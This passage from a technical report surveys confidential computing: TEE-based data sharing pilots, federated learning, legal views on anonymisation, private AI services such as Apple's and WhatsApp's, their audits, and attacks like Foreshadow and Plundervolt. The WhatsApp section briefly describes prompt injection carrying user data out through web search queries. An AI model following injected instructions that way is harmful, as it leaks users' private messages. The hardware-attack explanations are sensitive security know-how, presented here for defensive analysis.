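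The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began working in 2020 with Microsoft, Intel and the security company Fortanix on a way to test medical algorithms without showing patient data to the algorithms' developers. UCSF (2020) describes a first phase that used simulated records and an algorithm for identifying trauma patients who need a blood transfusion. The work led to a company, BeeKeeperAI. In June 2021 its platform sent a model to two data holders and tested it on patient data in SGX enclaves on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with Zero Trust technology*, the model's owner could not see the data, the data holders could not see the model, and BeeKeeperAI could see neither. The platform passed an outside audit against US health privacy rules, and the company planned a commercial release for March 2022.

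BeeKeeperAI's platform ran the model on each holder's records separately, so this was closer to evaluating a model confidentially than to the two-hospital example. The output can still be narrow. An Intel-sponsored article in VentureBeat described a planned test of software that reads eye images from diabetic patients, which would produce a report on the software's sensitivity and specificity. The partners building the platform forecast that it would markedly cut the time and cost of such studies.

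Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has tried a similar approach to detecting fraud. A criminal who moves money through several banks may look harmless to each of them. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe a design in which each bank trains a copy of Swift's fraud model on its own transactions and a server in a TEE combines the results. They also write that the banks' data stays encrypted even during computation, which would require a TEE at every bank, but they list one only for the server.

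Swift (2025) reported that, in trials with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions, a shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This gain came from learning from more banks and would be the same on an unprotected server. Swift credited "privacy-enhancing technologies" without naming TEEs, and planned a second phase with real transactions. J.P. Morgan reported a separate trial with BNY, RBC and others in which a jointly trained model performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled data. Both results support collaboration between banks, but neither tests how well the hardware protects their data.

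The best-documented case comes from official statistics. Indonesia's tourism ministry wanted to use foreign visitors' phones to count border crossings that immigration records miss. Visitors' phones switch between networks, so adding two operators' totals would count some people twice. Science|Business' *In pursuit of precision and privacy* explains that operators do not want competitors to see how much roaming traffic their base stations carry, because a rival could install equipment nearby to capture that traffic. In late 2018 the Estonian firms Positium and Cybernetica compared two large operators' data inside SGX, using Cybernetica's product Sharemind HI. They counted the roaming visitors who appeared in both data sets and could calculate each operator's real market share. Cybernetica's *Mobile phone data meets Sharemind HI*, a guest post by Positium, is the vendors' own account of this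 pilot.

Eurostat then tested the same product on a much larger scale. The test assumed that a mobile operator gives its subscribers new pseudonyms every 24 hours, so that its own analysts cannot follow anyone for longer. A statistical office, however, needs several months of movements to work out where people usually live. *A proof-of-concept solution for the secure private processing of longitudinal Mobile Network* (Ricciato, Siil and colleagues, 2021) describes a solution in which the enclave generates the daily keys from a master key that never leaves it, so only the enclave can link pseudonyms from different days. The enclave finds each person's usual locations, adds up the results, combines them with the office's confidential census data and suppresses small values before releasing the totals.

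Two departments of the mobile operator, the statistical office and an external auditor all had to approve and sign the code. The operator could check that no business secrets would leave, and the auditor could check the threshold for small values. Three of the four parties could also inspect the logs afterward. The most work in the project went into agreeing on who could see and control what.

An ordinary server processed three months of simulated data for 100 million subscribers in a few hours. The program had to decrypt one pseudonym per subscriber per day, up to about nine billion in all. The enclave could encrypt intermediate data and store it outside SGX's small protected memory quickly enough to avoid the bottleneck the engineers had feared. Intel issued two security patches during the project. The test shows that the speed is adequate, but it did not involve real subscribers or a real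 attacker.

In advertising, a brand knows who bought its product and a publisher knows who saw the advertisement. Counting the people who appear on both lists is the same calculation as in the hospital example. Google introduced confidential matching in 2024 and made it the default for Customer Match, which compares an advertiser's customer list with Google's own users. The service is in routine use, although it was first used to choose audiences rather than to measure sales. Google owns one of the two data sets and also runs the service, so the hardware has to protect advertisers' data from Google itself. The evidence that advertisers benefit consists mainly of Google's own statements.

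| Project | Parties | Data and scale | Hardware | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeeKeeperAI, 2021 | Model owner, two data holders | Patient records | Intel SGX on Azure | Model tested without either side seeing the other's secrets | Demonstration, followed by plans for a commercial product |
| Swift, 2025 | 13 financial institutions | 10 million artificial transactions | TEE for the central server, according to the 2024 design | Twice as effective as a one-institution model | Trial |
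| Indonesian tourism, 2018 | Two mobile operators, tourism ministry | Roaming records | Intel SGX | Overlap between operators' visitors | Pilot |
| Eurostat, 2020–2021 | One operator and one statistical office, both hypothetical | 100 million simulated subscribers, three months | Intel SGX | Processed in a few hours | Proof of concept |
| Google confidential matching, since 2024 | Google and its advertisers | Customer lists | TEEs run by Google | Matched audiences | Routine service |

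Three of the five projects ran on SGX, which Intel is now retiring. Anyone who wants to keep such a system running beyond the early 2030s will have to move it to a confidential virtual machine, which adds an operating system to the code that all parties must approve.

### Federated learning inside TEEs

Swift's trial used federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay with their owners. A central server, the aggregator, sends each participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains its copy on local data and returns only the changes to the weights. The aggregator averages these changes and uses the result to update the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

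The raw data never move, but the changes a bank sends back can reveal something about the transactions used to produce them, and an ordinary aggregator sees every bank's changes. Each bank also receives the full model and could steal it. A dishonest bank could add false examples, skip the training or send invented changes, and the others would have trouble noticing because nobody else can inspect its data.

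Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, propose running both the aggregator and every participant's training program in TEEs. Only the approved training program can then read the model's weights at a bank, and only the approved aggregation program can read the banks' changes to those weights. Attestation shows that each bank ran the agreed training steps with the agreed settings. Swift's published design puts only the aggregator in a TEE, which hides each bank's changes from Swift but does not prevent a bank from sending bad ones.

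In the full version, each bank also commits to its data before training starts. It computes a hash tree, the kind transparency logs use, over its data set and includes the root hash in its attestation report. The TEE checks every block it reads against the tree, so a bank cannot watch the model develop and then change its data to steer the result. A bank can still commit to bad data from the start, but it has to design the attack without knowing what the others will contribute. An auditor can later establish which data sets went into the model without seeing the data.

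Every machine must check the others' measurements against a list of acceptable ones before connecting. The aggregator's list includes the measurements of the banks' programs, and the banks' lists include the aggregator's. If each machine's measurement covered its list, the aggregator's measurement and the banks' would depend on each other. Guo and colleagues avoid this by including the aggregator's list in its measurement but leaving the banks' lists out of theirs. The banks, whose data is at risk, can then see which other programs the aggregator will accept.

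Their prototype sends the attestation report in a self-signed certificate during the TLS handshake. Sardar and colleagues found this pattern vulnerable to diversion, so a newer version would also need to verify whose machine the aggregator runs on.

The protection reduced training throughput by about 5% in a small image-recognition task on AMD machines in Microsoft's cloud. Checking the hash tree slowed sequential reads by up to 40%, but this had little effect on throughput because training spends most of its time on arithmetic. Guo and colleagues call these results initial and say larger tests are needed. Their prediction that this approach will become the default for federated learning goes well beyond that evidence.

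TEEs do not stop the finished model from memorizing individual records, so differential privacy is still necessary. In ordinary federated learning, each participant adds noise to its own changes to the model because it does not trust the aggregator. If 13 banks each add independent noise of the same size, the noise in the total is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ times as large as one bank's. An aggregator in a TEE can add the noise once, after combining the changes, which produces a more accurate model for the same level of protection. The banks must then trust the TEE with changes that carry no noise. A bank that runs its part on its own server also has physical access to the machine, which the chip makers' threat models exclude.

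### Comparison with cryptographic methods

Secure multiparty computation can produce the same joint result without special hardware. The parties split their data into random pieces and send them to several servers, usually run by different organizations. No server can learn anything from its own pieces.

Suppose the two hospitals only want the sum of their case numbers, 48 and 31, and use three servers that calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits. Hospital A splits 48 into 613, 207 and 228, which add up to 1,048. Hospital B splits 31 into 150, 902 and 979, which add up to 2,031. Each server adds the two pieces it received:

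$$613 + 150 = 763, \qquad 207 + 902 \equiv 109, \qquad 228 + 979 \equiv 207 \pmod{1000}$$

The servers publish these totals, and $763 + 109 + 207 \equiv 79$, the correct sum. Each piece on its own is a random number.

Each server can do its part of an addition alone, but to multiply or compare secret values, the servers have to exchange messages. Matching two lists of patients requires many comparisons, so the speed of the network limits the speed of the computation. The method has still been practical for some tasks since 2008, when Danish farmers used it in an auction of sugar beet contracts. Utrecht University's *Cryptographic techniques* describes a hospital and an insurer that used it to compare the average medical costs of patients who did and did not use an app.

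Homomorphic encryption needs less communication because one server can do the whole calculation on encrypted data, but it requires far more computation. Someone also has to decrypt the result. A single key holder could decrypt the inputs too, so joint analyses often use versions in which several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything.

| | TEE | Multiparty computation | Homomorphic encryption |
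|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Near normal for many programs | Slower, limited by messages between servers | Slowest for most tasks, limited by computation |
| Whom the parties trust | Chip maker, and whoever can open the machine | Enough of the servers' operators not to collude | Whoever holds the decryption key |
| Typical failure | A flaw or physical attack exposes all data on the machine | Colluding operators combine their pieces | Key holder decrypts the inputs |
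| Correct result | Attestation identifies the program | Only some protocols detect cheating servers | Needs an additional proof |

The differences in how these approaches fail matter more to some groups than to others. Two rival banks may find it easier to trust Intel than to find three server operators who will never collude. National statistical offices in different countries already have independent operators and may not want to depend on an American chip. A flaw in a TEE can also emerge suddenly and affect every user of that chip, whereas an attacker has to corrupt several organizations one at a time.

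Deployment is another obstacle. Multiparty computation takes special skills, and according to the slides for *JOCONDE MPCaaS*, starting from scratch for every pilot is wasteful. *Privacy preserving location data analytics* (Kubo, 2022) compares two versions of Cybernetica's Sharemind. The multiparty version needs a distributed set of servers, while the SGX version runs on a single server.

Eurostat's JOCONDE project runs each server of a multiparty computation inside a TEE. Efficient protocols often assume that every server follows the rules, and attestation can show that it does. If one TEE leaks, the attacker gets only random pieces. Pullonen-Raudvere and colleagues also suggest using a different chip design for each server, so an attacker would have to break several at once. Adding a second chip maker improves secrecy here because the data is split, whereas running the whole X-ray program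 on two makers' chips would have weakened it.

The combination runs at the slower speed of multiparty computation, but it can use simpler protocols than multiparty computation alone would need to protect against cheating servers. Cybernetica, which did the work for Eurostat and sells both technologies, says the project ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and produced specifications and a small prototype, leaving a production system to future projects.

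### What data protection authorities say

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Companies that sell clean rooms would like personal data processed in a TEE to count as anonymous, but regulators have not accepted this.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymization. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. The Board took this approach from a ruling by the EU's highest court in *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute over pseudonymized comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy. The ruling gave little practical guidance, and the parties withdrew the case before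 a lower court could apply it, as Internet Policy Review's *A landmark ruling without a sequel* recounts.

This relative approach gives TEEs a possible legal role. A cloud provider that hosts the two hospitals' encrypted lists could argue that it has no realistic way to identify anyone. The strength of that argument depends on how hard the TEE is to break, including for someone with access to the server. The hospitals can't make the same argument because each holds its own patients' names, so they still need a lawful reason to carry out the analysis.

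The result needs a separate assessment. According to Europrivacy (2026), the draft treats data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. If the data fail any of these tests, further analysis may still show that they are anonymous for a particular recipient. A single count of 48 would probably pass, but a series of counts would fail if hospital A could use it to work out one woman's diagnosis, even if every calculation took place in a TEE.

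*Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft does not specify when to use secure enclaves, differential privacy or minimum group sizes. The Board accepted comments on it until October 30, 2026. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the Board's separate guidelines on scientific research list secure processing environments and privacy-enhancing technologies among possible safeguards. Guidance from the Board and the European Commission on data sharing under the Digital Markets Act also treats a closed environment as relevant to whether data are anonymous, according to SCL's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office covered TEEs in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies and warned that such tools do not make unlawful processing lawful.

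Decentriq, a company that sells clean rooms based on enclaves, argues that a publisher in a traditional clean room could combine query results with its own customer list, so the data probably remain personal for the publisher. That is a fair reading of the ruling. But Decentriq also makes the much stronger claim that its enclaves turn the legal test into "a mathematical proof". Attestation does not prove that nobody can extract data from the chip, and a publisher can combine results with its own list whether or not an enclave produced them.

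Cybernetica's legal experts reached a more modest conclusion in the mobile-phone project for Eurostat. Ricciato and colleagues report that the system could serve as one of the safeguards that the GDPR requires for statistical work. The legal experts could not give a single answer for all EU countries, because national laws on statistics and telecommunications differ. They called for a clearer legal basis for operators to share the data at all.

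## Private messaging and AI services for consumers

Two hospitals that share a data clean room can hire someone to read the program and check the attestation report, but hardly anyone who uses a messaging app will do either. The app has to check the report automatically, and its users depend on outside researchers to examine the server's software. Usually one company writes the app and runs the server, so users have to decide whether to believe that the company can't read the data its servers process.

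### Signal's contact discovery

Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit, has to find out which of a new user's contacts also use it. Uploading the user's address book would give Signal a record of who knows whom. Early versions instead uploaded a shortened hash of each phone number, but this offered little protection because there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone with the hashes can hash every number and compare.

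In September 2017 Signal published a replacement that compares phone numbers inside an SGX enclave. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, explained in *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017) that publishing the server's source code was not enough, because Signal or an intruder could secretly run a different version, and a government might order Signal to do so. The app therefore sends contacts only to an enclave whose measurement matches the published code, which builds reproducibly. Signal ran the enclave on its server to protect customers' data from Signal itself, whereas most examples of SGX at the time ran it on the customer's device to protect films from the customer.

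The host could still see which memory addresses the enclave used. For example, the enclave might store all registered numbers in a hash table, which assigns each number a fixed place. The host can work out the layout because it supplies the list of registered users and can submit test requests. If the enclave then reads the place for Ana's number, the host can tell that Ana is in somebody's address book, even though the memory is encrypted.

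Signal's engineers therefore reversed the lookup. The enclave collects requests from many users and puts all their contacts in a small table. It then goes through the complete list of registered users and looks each one up in the table, writing a result whether or not it finds a match. The host can observe a lookup for every registered user, so the lookups reveal nothing as long as the positions of the contacts in the table stay hidden from the host.

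To hide that, the enclave goes through every contact in the batch for each line of the table, writing each contact either to a real slot or to a dummy slot in that line. If the batch has 1,000 contacts, every line receives 1,000 writes. A small leak remains because each line has room for only 12 contacts. If 13 registered users belong to the same line, the host can infer that the batch does not contain all 13.

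This method reads the whole list of users for every batch. In 2022 Signal switched to Path ORAM, a form of oblivious RAM explained in *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022). The enclave stores its data in a binary tree and assigns each block of data to a random leaf. The block can be anywhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read it, the enclave reads the entire path, assigns the block a new random leaf and writes the path back. If another user then looks up the same number, the enclave reads a newly chosen path, so the host cannot recognize the repeated lookup.

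For a billion users, the tree has about 30 levels. Finding one number by repeatedly halving a sorted list takes about 30 steps, and each step reads and writes one path:

$$30 \times (30 + 30) = 1{,}800$$

A full scan would take a billion reads. Comparing read counts exaggerates the practical gain, because one scan can serve a whole batch of requests and Path ORAM needs extra work to decide where to put each block. The savings were still large. In *EnigMap*, Tinoco, Gao and Shi put Signal's needs at 500 servers with the 2017 method and six with the 2022 method.

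The enclave was still vulnerable to ordinary programming mistakes, even though it hid its access pattern. CyberInsider reports that security researchers at V12 found two flaws in the contact discovery code. A malicious host controls when the enclave's threads run, and V12 used this to make them interfere with each other. Either flaw let the host extract a private key that it could use to impersonate the enclave and decrypt users' queries. V12 built working attacks and tested them on hardware matching the Azure machines that Signal uses. Signal has fixed both flaws. Users could not have detected the problem through attestation, because the enclave was running the code that Signal had approved.

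### Apple's five requirements

Signal's enclave does one narrow job, but an AI assistant needs much more software, and people may send it their messages, plans and medical questions. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too complex for the models on its phones and computers. At first it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements, and Meta later adopted a very similar list for WhatsApp.

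Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterward. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that this is probably incompatible with training on users' requests, because a model retains traces of its training data in its weights.

Enforceable guarantees are privacy protections that the system enforces by technical means. They cannot depend on outside components, and error-logging tools must not weaken them. The ban on privileged runtime access applies to Apple's own engineers, who should have no special way into a server even during a serious outage. They also must not be able to create one by loading more software onto a running machine. Verifiable transparency lets outside researchers inspect the software and confirm that Apple's servers run it.

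Non-targetability is the least familiar of the five, and Trail of Bits had not seen it applied to machine learning before. It allows for the possibility that somebody will break into a few servers, and requires that the attacker still cannot steer a chosen person's requests to them. Suppose an attacker controls $k$ of $n$ servers and the system picks a server at random for each request. The chance that at least one of a person's $m$ requests reaches the attacker is

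$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m$$

If the attacker controls one server in 1,000, a single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching it. Over 500 requests, the chance that at least one of them reaches it rises to 39%. Non-targetability stops the attacker from choosing the victim, but it doesn't keep any one person safe indefinitely. An intelligence agency that wants one journalist's requests would have to compromise a large share of the servers, which is expensive and hard to hide. Non-targetability is therefore a useful complement to TEEs, whose makers don't promise protection against someone who opens a server in private.

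On Apple's own servers, Apple designs the chip, operates the machine, writes the software and makes the phone that checks the attestation, so there is no independent root of trust. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to make up for this by publishing a detailed security guide and paying researchers who find flaws in its privacy claims. Users have to rely on those researchers to notice if Apple breaks its promises.

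### Running Apple's service on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. It had built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini family, and it needed Nvidia GPUs for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on a person's behalf. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan chip, which helps ensure that a server starts with the right firmware. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell.

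Apple is now a customer of Google's cloud. Partly because of side channels, Apple does not rely on the isolation of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) alone to stop attackers with privileged access to the host, so it counts all the software on the machine as part of the trusted computing base, from the firmware and Google's host operating system to the application. Researchers must be able to inspect all of this software, and nobody may have administrator access to any of it.

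This goes against the usual aim of keeping the trusted base small, but the operator has much less opportunity to spy on a guest through timing and page use if the hypervisor is a published program that nobody can log in to. Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose. Few other customers could have persuaded a cloud provider to do the same, although Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Google's other customers will benefit from the work.

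Apple also requires roots of trust from at least two independent vendors to attest to the software of any component that could leak user data if compromised. Someone who stole a signing key only from Intel could not impersonate such a component. To guard against supply chain tampering, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. If phones reject machines that are missing from the ledger, the ledger should also prevent attested connections from being diverted to servers elsewhere.

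The software inside the CVMs has further barriers against attack. A separate process does the initial parsing of incoming network data, a step in which attackers often find flaws. The programs that run the model restart frequently, so an intruder cannot stay in one for long. The attestation keys are kept in a separate CVM that is isolated from outside input.

In its June announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and promised to publish all the binaries and an updated security guide. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. But users still have to trust Apple not to approve something harmful, as they did when the service ran only on Apple's machines.

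### One request through WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. If a user asked an AI model on Meta's servers to summarize them, Meta would normally receive a readable copy. Meta built Private Processing to avoid this. The following steps come from the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025).

Suppose Leila asks WhatsApp to summarize 80 unread messages from her family:

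1. **Anonymous credential.** Her phone shows Meta that it is running the genuine app and receives a token. A cryptographic technique called blinding prevents Meta from linking the token to her when the phone uses it later. Meta can still limit how many tokens each phone gets.
2. **Gateway key.** The phone downloads the public key of Meta's gateway from Fastly, a separate network company. If Meta distributed the key, it could give Leila a unique one and recognize her requests by it.
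3. **Relay.** The phone encrypts its request with that key and sends it through a relay run by Fastly, which removes her internet address. Fastly can see where the request came from but cannot read it. Meta's gateway can remove the outer layer of encryption but cannot see who sent the request.
4. **Choice of server.** The gateway checks the token and chooses a CVM based on region and load, without knowing that the request is Leila's.
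5. **Attested session.** The phone opens an encrypted session with the CVM and checks its attestation report, including the nonce, AMD's certificates and the firmware version. It also looks for signatures from Cloudflare, another network company, which show that the software is in a log of approved versions. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
6. **Summary.** The phone sends the messages, which only the CVM can decrypt. The CVM passes them over attested connections to other CVMs, where the models run on Nvidia GPUs. It returns the summary and keeps no copy. If Leila asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

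Meta's engineers cannot log in to these machines. They can see an error message only if its text matches an approved list, and the filter that applies the list is part of the measured software.

For some features, the phone bypasses the relay once the gateway has chosen a CVM. It sends its requests there directly over Meta's network, and Meta may see the user's internet address. According to the white paper, non-targetability then depends on random selection from a sufficiently large pool and a strict limit on retries. Without that limit, Meta could keep rejecting Leila's connection until the system happened to choose a compromised server.

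Web search creates a larger exception. If Leila asks an AI assistant in WhatsApp about recent news, a model inside the CVM writes a search query, and the CVM sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity and limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters, but that is enough text to reveal a name and a diagnosis. Users can view the queries or turn search off.

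The white paper is inconsistent about this risk. According to its threat model, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, cannot expose data because these features share nothing with outsiders. But the chapter on web search gives prompt injection as a reason to limit the number of queries. That chapter is right, because a search query can carry data to outsiders.

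Other threats remain, including relay attacks on the attested connections. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from its threat model, and it relies on guarded buildings and non-targetability to limit physical attacks by its own staff.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service for its Pixel phones in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service helps the Magic Cue feature make timely suggestions and lets the Recorder app summarize transcripts in more languages. Like WhatsApp, the service uses anonymous tokens and relays run by other companies to hide who sent a request.

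The main difference is the hardware that runs the models. Google's technical brief describes an AMD-based TEE for work on ordinary processors, but large models run on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. For TPUs, Google claims only that a "hardened" platform has security properties comparable to a typical TEE. Google unveiled a confidential version of the TPU a year later. Users of the original service therefore had to trust Google's account of its own chips, as users of Apple's first servers had to trust Apple.

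The security firm NCC Group examined selected parts of the system (*Public Report*, 2025). *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the reviewers found a timing side channel in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many simultaneous users create a lot of noise. That argument is weaker when fewer people are using the relay.

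### The audits of WhatsApp

Two security firms audited WhatsApp's system for Meta. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, including eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. It left the remaining eight, all minor, unfixed and gave a reason for each.

Four of the flaws could each have let an attacker read messages without breaking AMD's encryption, even though the phone had accepted an attestation report.

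One involved settings that the chip had not measured, because the CVM loaded them from a configuration file after the measurement was complete. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that makes Linux load extra code into a program, and that code could have copied every message to another server. The measurement would not have changed. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and checks for dangerous settings by name.

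Similarly, the measurement did not cover the hardware tables that an operating system reads at startup to learn what devices the machine has. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device that needed access to protected memory, and the guest would have granted it. Meta wrote a custom bootloader to verify the tables, so any tampering now changes the measurement.

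The phone also read AMD's security patch level from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could report a false version. Researchers had already shown how to extract keys from some older versions. The phone now reads the patch level from AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key, which the firmware cannot forge because AMD signs it. It rejects anything below a minimum set in the app.

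Finally, the attestation reports were reusable because they contained no nonce. An attacker who stole the keys for one session could have saved them with the matching report and set up a fake server anywhere, which phones would have accepted indefinitely. Meta added a nonce, a random value from the phone, to each report. Trail of Bits advised other developers to also tie the report to the handshake itself, which is good advice because a nonce alone does not stop relay attacks.

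Trail of Bits concludes that Meta would have found many of the problems by testing how the system responded to malicious input and misbehaving components. It attributes the problems to implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the other audit in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, postponed one and accepted the risk of four. Both audits found the mistake with the patch level.

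Three of NCC Group's other findings show how easily a small detail can defeat the design's protections. Meta was distributing the gateway key, which could have let it identify chosen users without another company's help. The hypervisor could attach unneeded network connections to the CVM, and data could leave through them. Phones did not check the age of the log's signature, so an attacker could have kept using an old CVM image with known flaws. Meta fixed all three problems.

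Encrypted messages can also leak information through their length. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that a malicious member of a group chat could write a message designed to produce a summary of a recognizable length, which someone watching the network might then spot without decrypting it. They consider some risk of this kind unavoidable in any practical system.

### What outsiders can verify

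These services publish much more about their inner workings than most online services do, but they leave different gaps:

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal contact discovery | Intel SGX | Source code, with reproducible builds of the enclave |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, original version | Apple's own chips | Security guide and server software |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, Nvidia Blackwell, Google Titan | Open-source host software; Apple promised all binaries and access to live test machines |
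| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia H100 | Binaries for eligible researchers, white paper and two audits |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD-based TEE, hardened TPU platform | Technical brief and a review of selected parts |

Signal offers the strongest evidence because anyone can read the enclave's source code and confirm that the server runs it. This access also let V12, an outsider, find subtle errors in the code, which Signal could then correct.

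Meta gives researchers compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. In April 2025, Meta promised to publish source code for certain components, including the code that verifies attestation. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Meta may also withhold a compiled program, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that a supplier doesn't want disclosed yet. During that period, phones can send messages to software that is in the log but no outside researcher has seen.

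Meta does not publish the models or the system prompts, which are its standing instructions to the models. Cloudflare signs hashes of both, so researchers can tell when Meta changes a prompt but cannot read it. This is a significant omission because the prompts help determine how much of a conversation goes into a web search.

Meta describes the log as a simple list maintained by Cloudflare, without the usual hash tree, so users must trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. They must also trust Fastly not to help Meta identify them. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users. Their main incentive to refuse an improper request is that their reputations would suffer if somebody found out they had complied.

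The checks on the server also depend on the app that performs them. WhatsApp's app is closed source, so confirming that it rejects a bad attestation report requires analyzing the compiled program. Users can turn on a record of what their phone sent and which attestation reports it received. This record can help a researcher investigate, but relying on it still requires trusting the app, which produces the record.

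An audit can examine private source code that other outsiders never see, but it covers only the version reviewed. Meta updates the base image of its CVMs about once a week, and Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code at launch might differ from what they reviewed. The log can show that the software has changed since the audit, but someone still has to examine the change.

### Mainstream AI services without documented protection

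Most direct use of the leading AI models has no comparable protection. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of four major providers as of May 22, 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a way to run its models confidentially. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which sell access to models from several companies, did not offer TEE protection through their interfaces either. Google and Amazon both rent out TEEs, but to use one for AI, customers generally have to run a model in it themselves instead of calling the standard service.

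Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology and estimates that providers could close it in two to three years. This seems plausible because Anthropic helped design such a system in 2025, and Apple and Meta already run them for large numbers of users.

Monitoring for misuse may be a bigger obstacle. Ansari notes that OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. If a provider cannot read prompts, its staff cannot review suspicious ones. WhatsApp partly solves this by running a model inside a CVM that checks each summary against Meta's rules. It also hides the size of the traffic to its classification models so that Meta cannot infer their verdicts. The system can block a bad answer, but Meta cannot see a pattern of suspicious requests from one person. That may be acceptable for summaries of family messages,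 but it is harder to accept for a provider that wants to catch someone planning a cyberattack over several weeks.

Some OpenAI customers can arrange for the company not to retain their data. This reduces what a later intruder could steal, but OpenAI's servers still process their prompts in readable form, and customers get no attestation report showing what happens to them there.

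## Attacks by software that controls the host

WhatsApp's auditors found mistakes in the software that Meta had built around AMD's processors. Other researchers have broken the processors' own protections using only software. They act as a hostile operator, which the chip makers' threat models explicitly include. AMD assumes that a malicious hypervisor can pause, copy and migrate a guest and inject interrupts into it, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect the guest even then. A chip maker therefore cannot dismiss these attacks as out of scope, as it can with TEE.fail and DDRop, which need a circuit board between the processor and its memory.

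Each attack exploits a narrow assumption that turned out to be false, for example that a value written to memory has arrived there, and almost none of them break the encryption.

### Foreshadow and Plundervolt

Foreshadow (CVE-2018-3615), the first severe break of SGX, became public in August 2018. Two research teams had found it independently and reported it to Intel that January. To save time, a processor starts work on instructions before it knows whether they are allowed, and discards the results if they are not. Foreshadow disproved the SGX designers' assumption that an outsider could learn nothing from discarded work. Under certain conditions, the processor briefly used an enclave's real data from its innermost cache, where data is unencrypted, before refusing the access. This left traces that an attacker could recover by timing later memory accesses.

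The researchers could read entire enclaves, including the Intel enclave that signs attestation reports. They could use its key to forge a report for an enclave that did not exist. At the time, SGX used group signatures to protect users' privacy, so a report showed that a genuine Intel processor had signed it, but not which one. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore impersonate any machine in a large group.

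Intel responded with new microcode (a processor's updatable low-level instructions) that cleared the innermost cache whenever a program left an enclave. This did not help if the attacker's program was running on the same core at the same time, which hyperthreading makes possible by letting two programs share a core and its cache. Intel's attestation service therefore began to flag machines that had hyperthreading switched on.

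Replacing the keys took longer. Intel could block an individual stolen key only after obtaining the key or a signature it knew was forged. It chose to renew the keys of all affected machines, a process it calls TCB recovery. The microcode update raised the processor's security version number, and a patched machine used secrets tied to the new number to obtain a new attestation key from Intel. Intel's service then reported machines with old keys as out of date. Each customer had to decide when to stop accepting those machines and remained exposed to forgeries until it did.

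Plundervolt (CVE-2019-11157), published in December 2019, exploited a power-saving feature that let privileged software lower the voltage of many Intel processors. If the voltage went slightly too low, the processor made mistakes in multiplication. SGX's memory encryption detects changes to data outside the processor, but not wrong results calculated inside it. The researchers used such mistakes to extract RSA and AES keys from enclaves.

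One mistake is enough to reveal an RSA key. The public number $N$ is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. To sign a message $m$ faster, most software calculates the signature separately for each prime and then combines the two halves. If only the half for $q$ is wrong, the faulty signature $S'$ still satisfies the public equation for $p$, so with the public exponent $e$ anyone can calculate

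$$\gcd(S'^{\,e} - m,\; N) = p$$

Dividing $N$ by $p$ gives $q$, which reveals the whole private key. Cryptographers have known of this attack since the 1990s, and a program can prevent it by verifying each signature before releasing it. Intel issued updates that locked the voltage setting, and attestation could show whether a machine had them. The updates also stopped laptop owners from lowering the voltage to keep their machines cool.

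### StackWarp and corrupted execution

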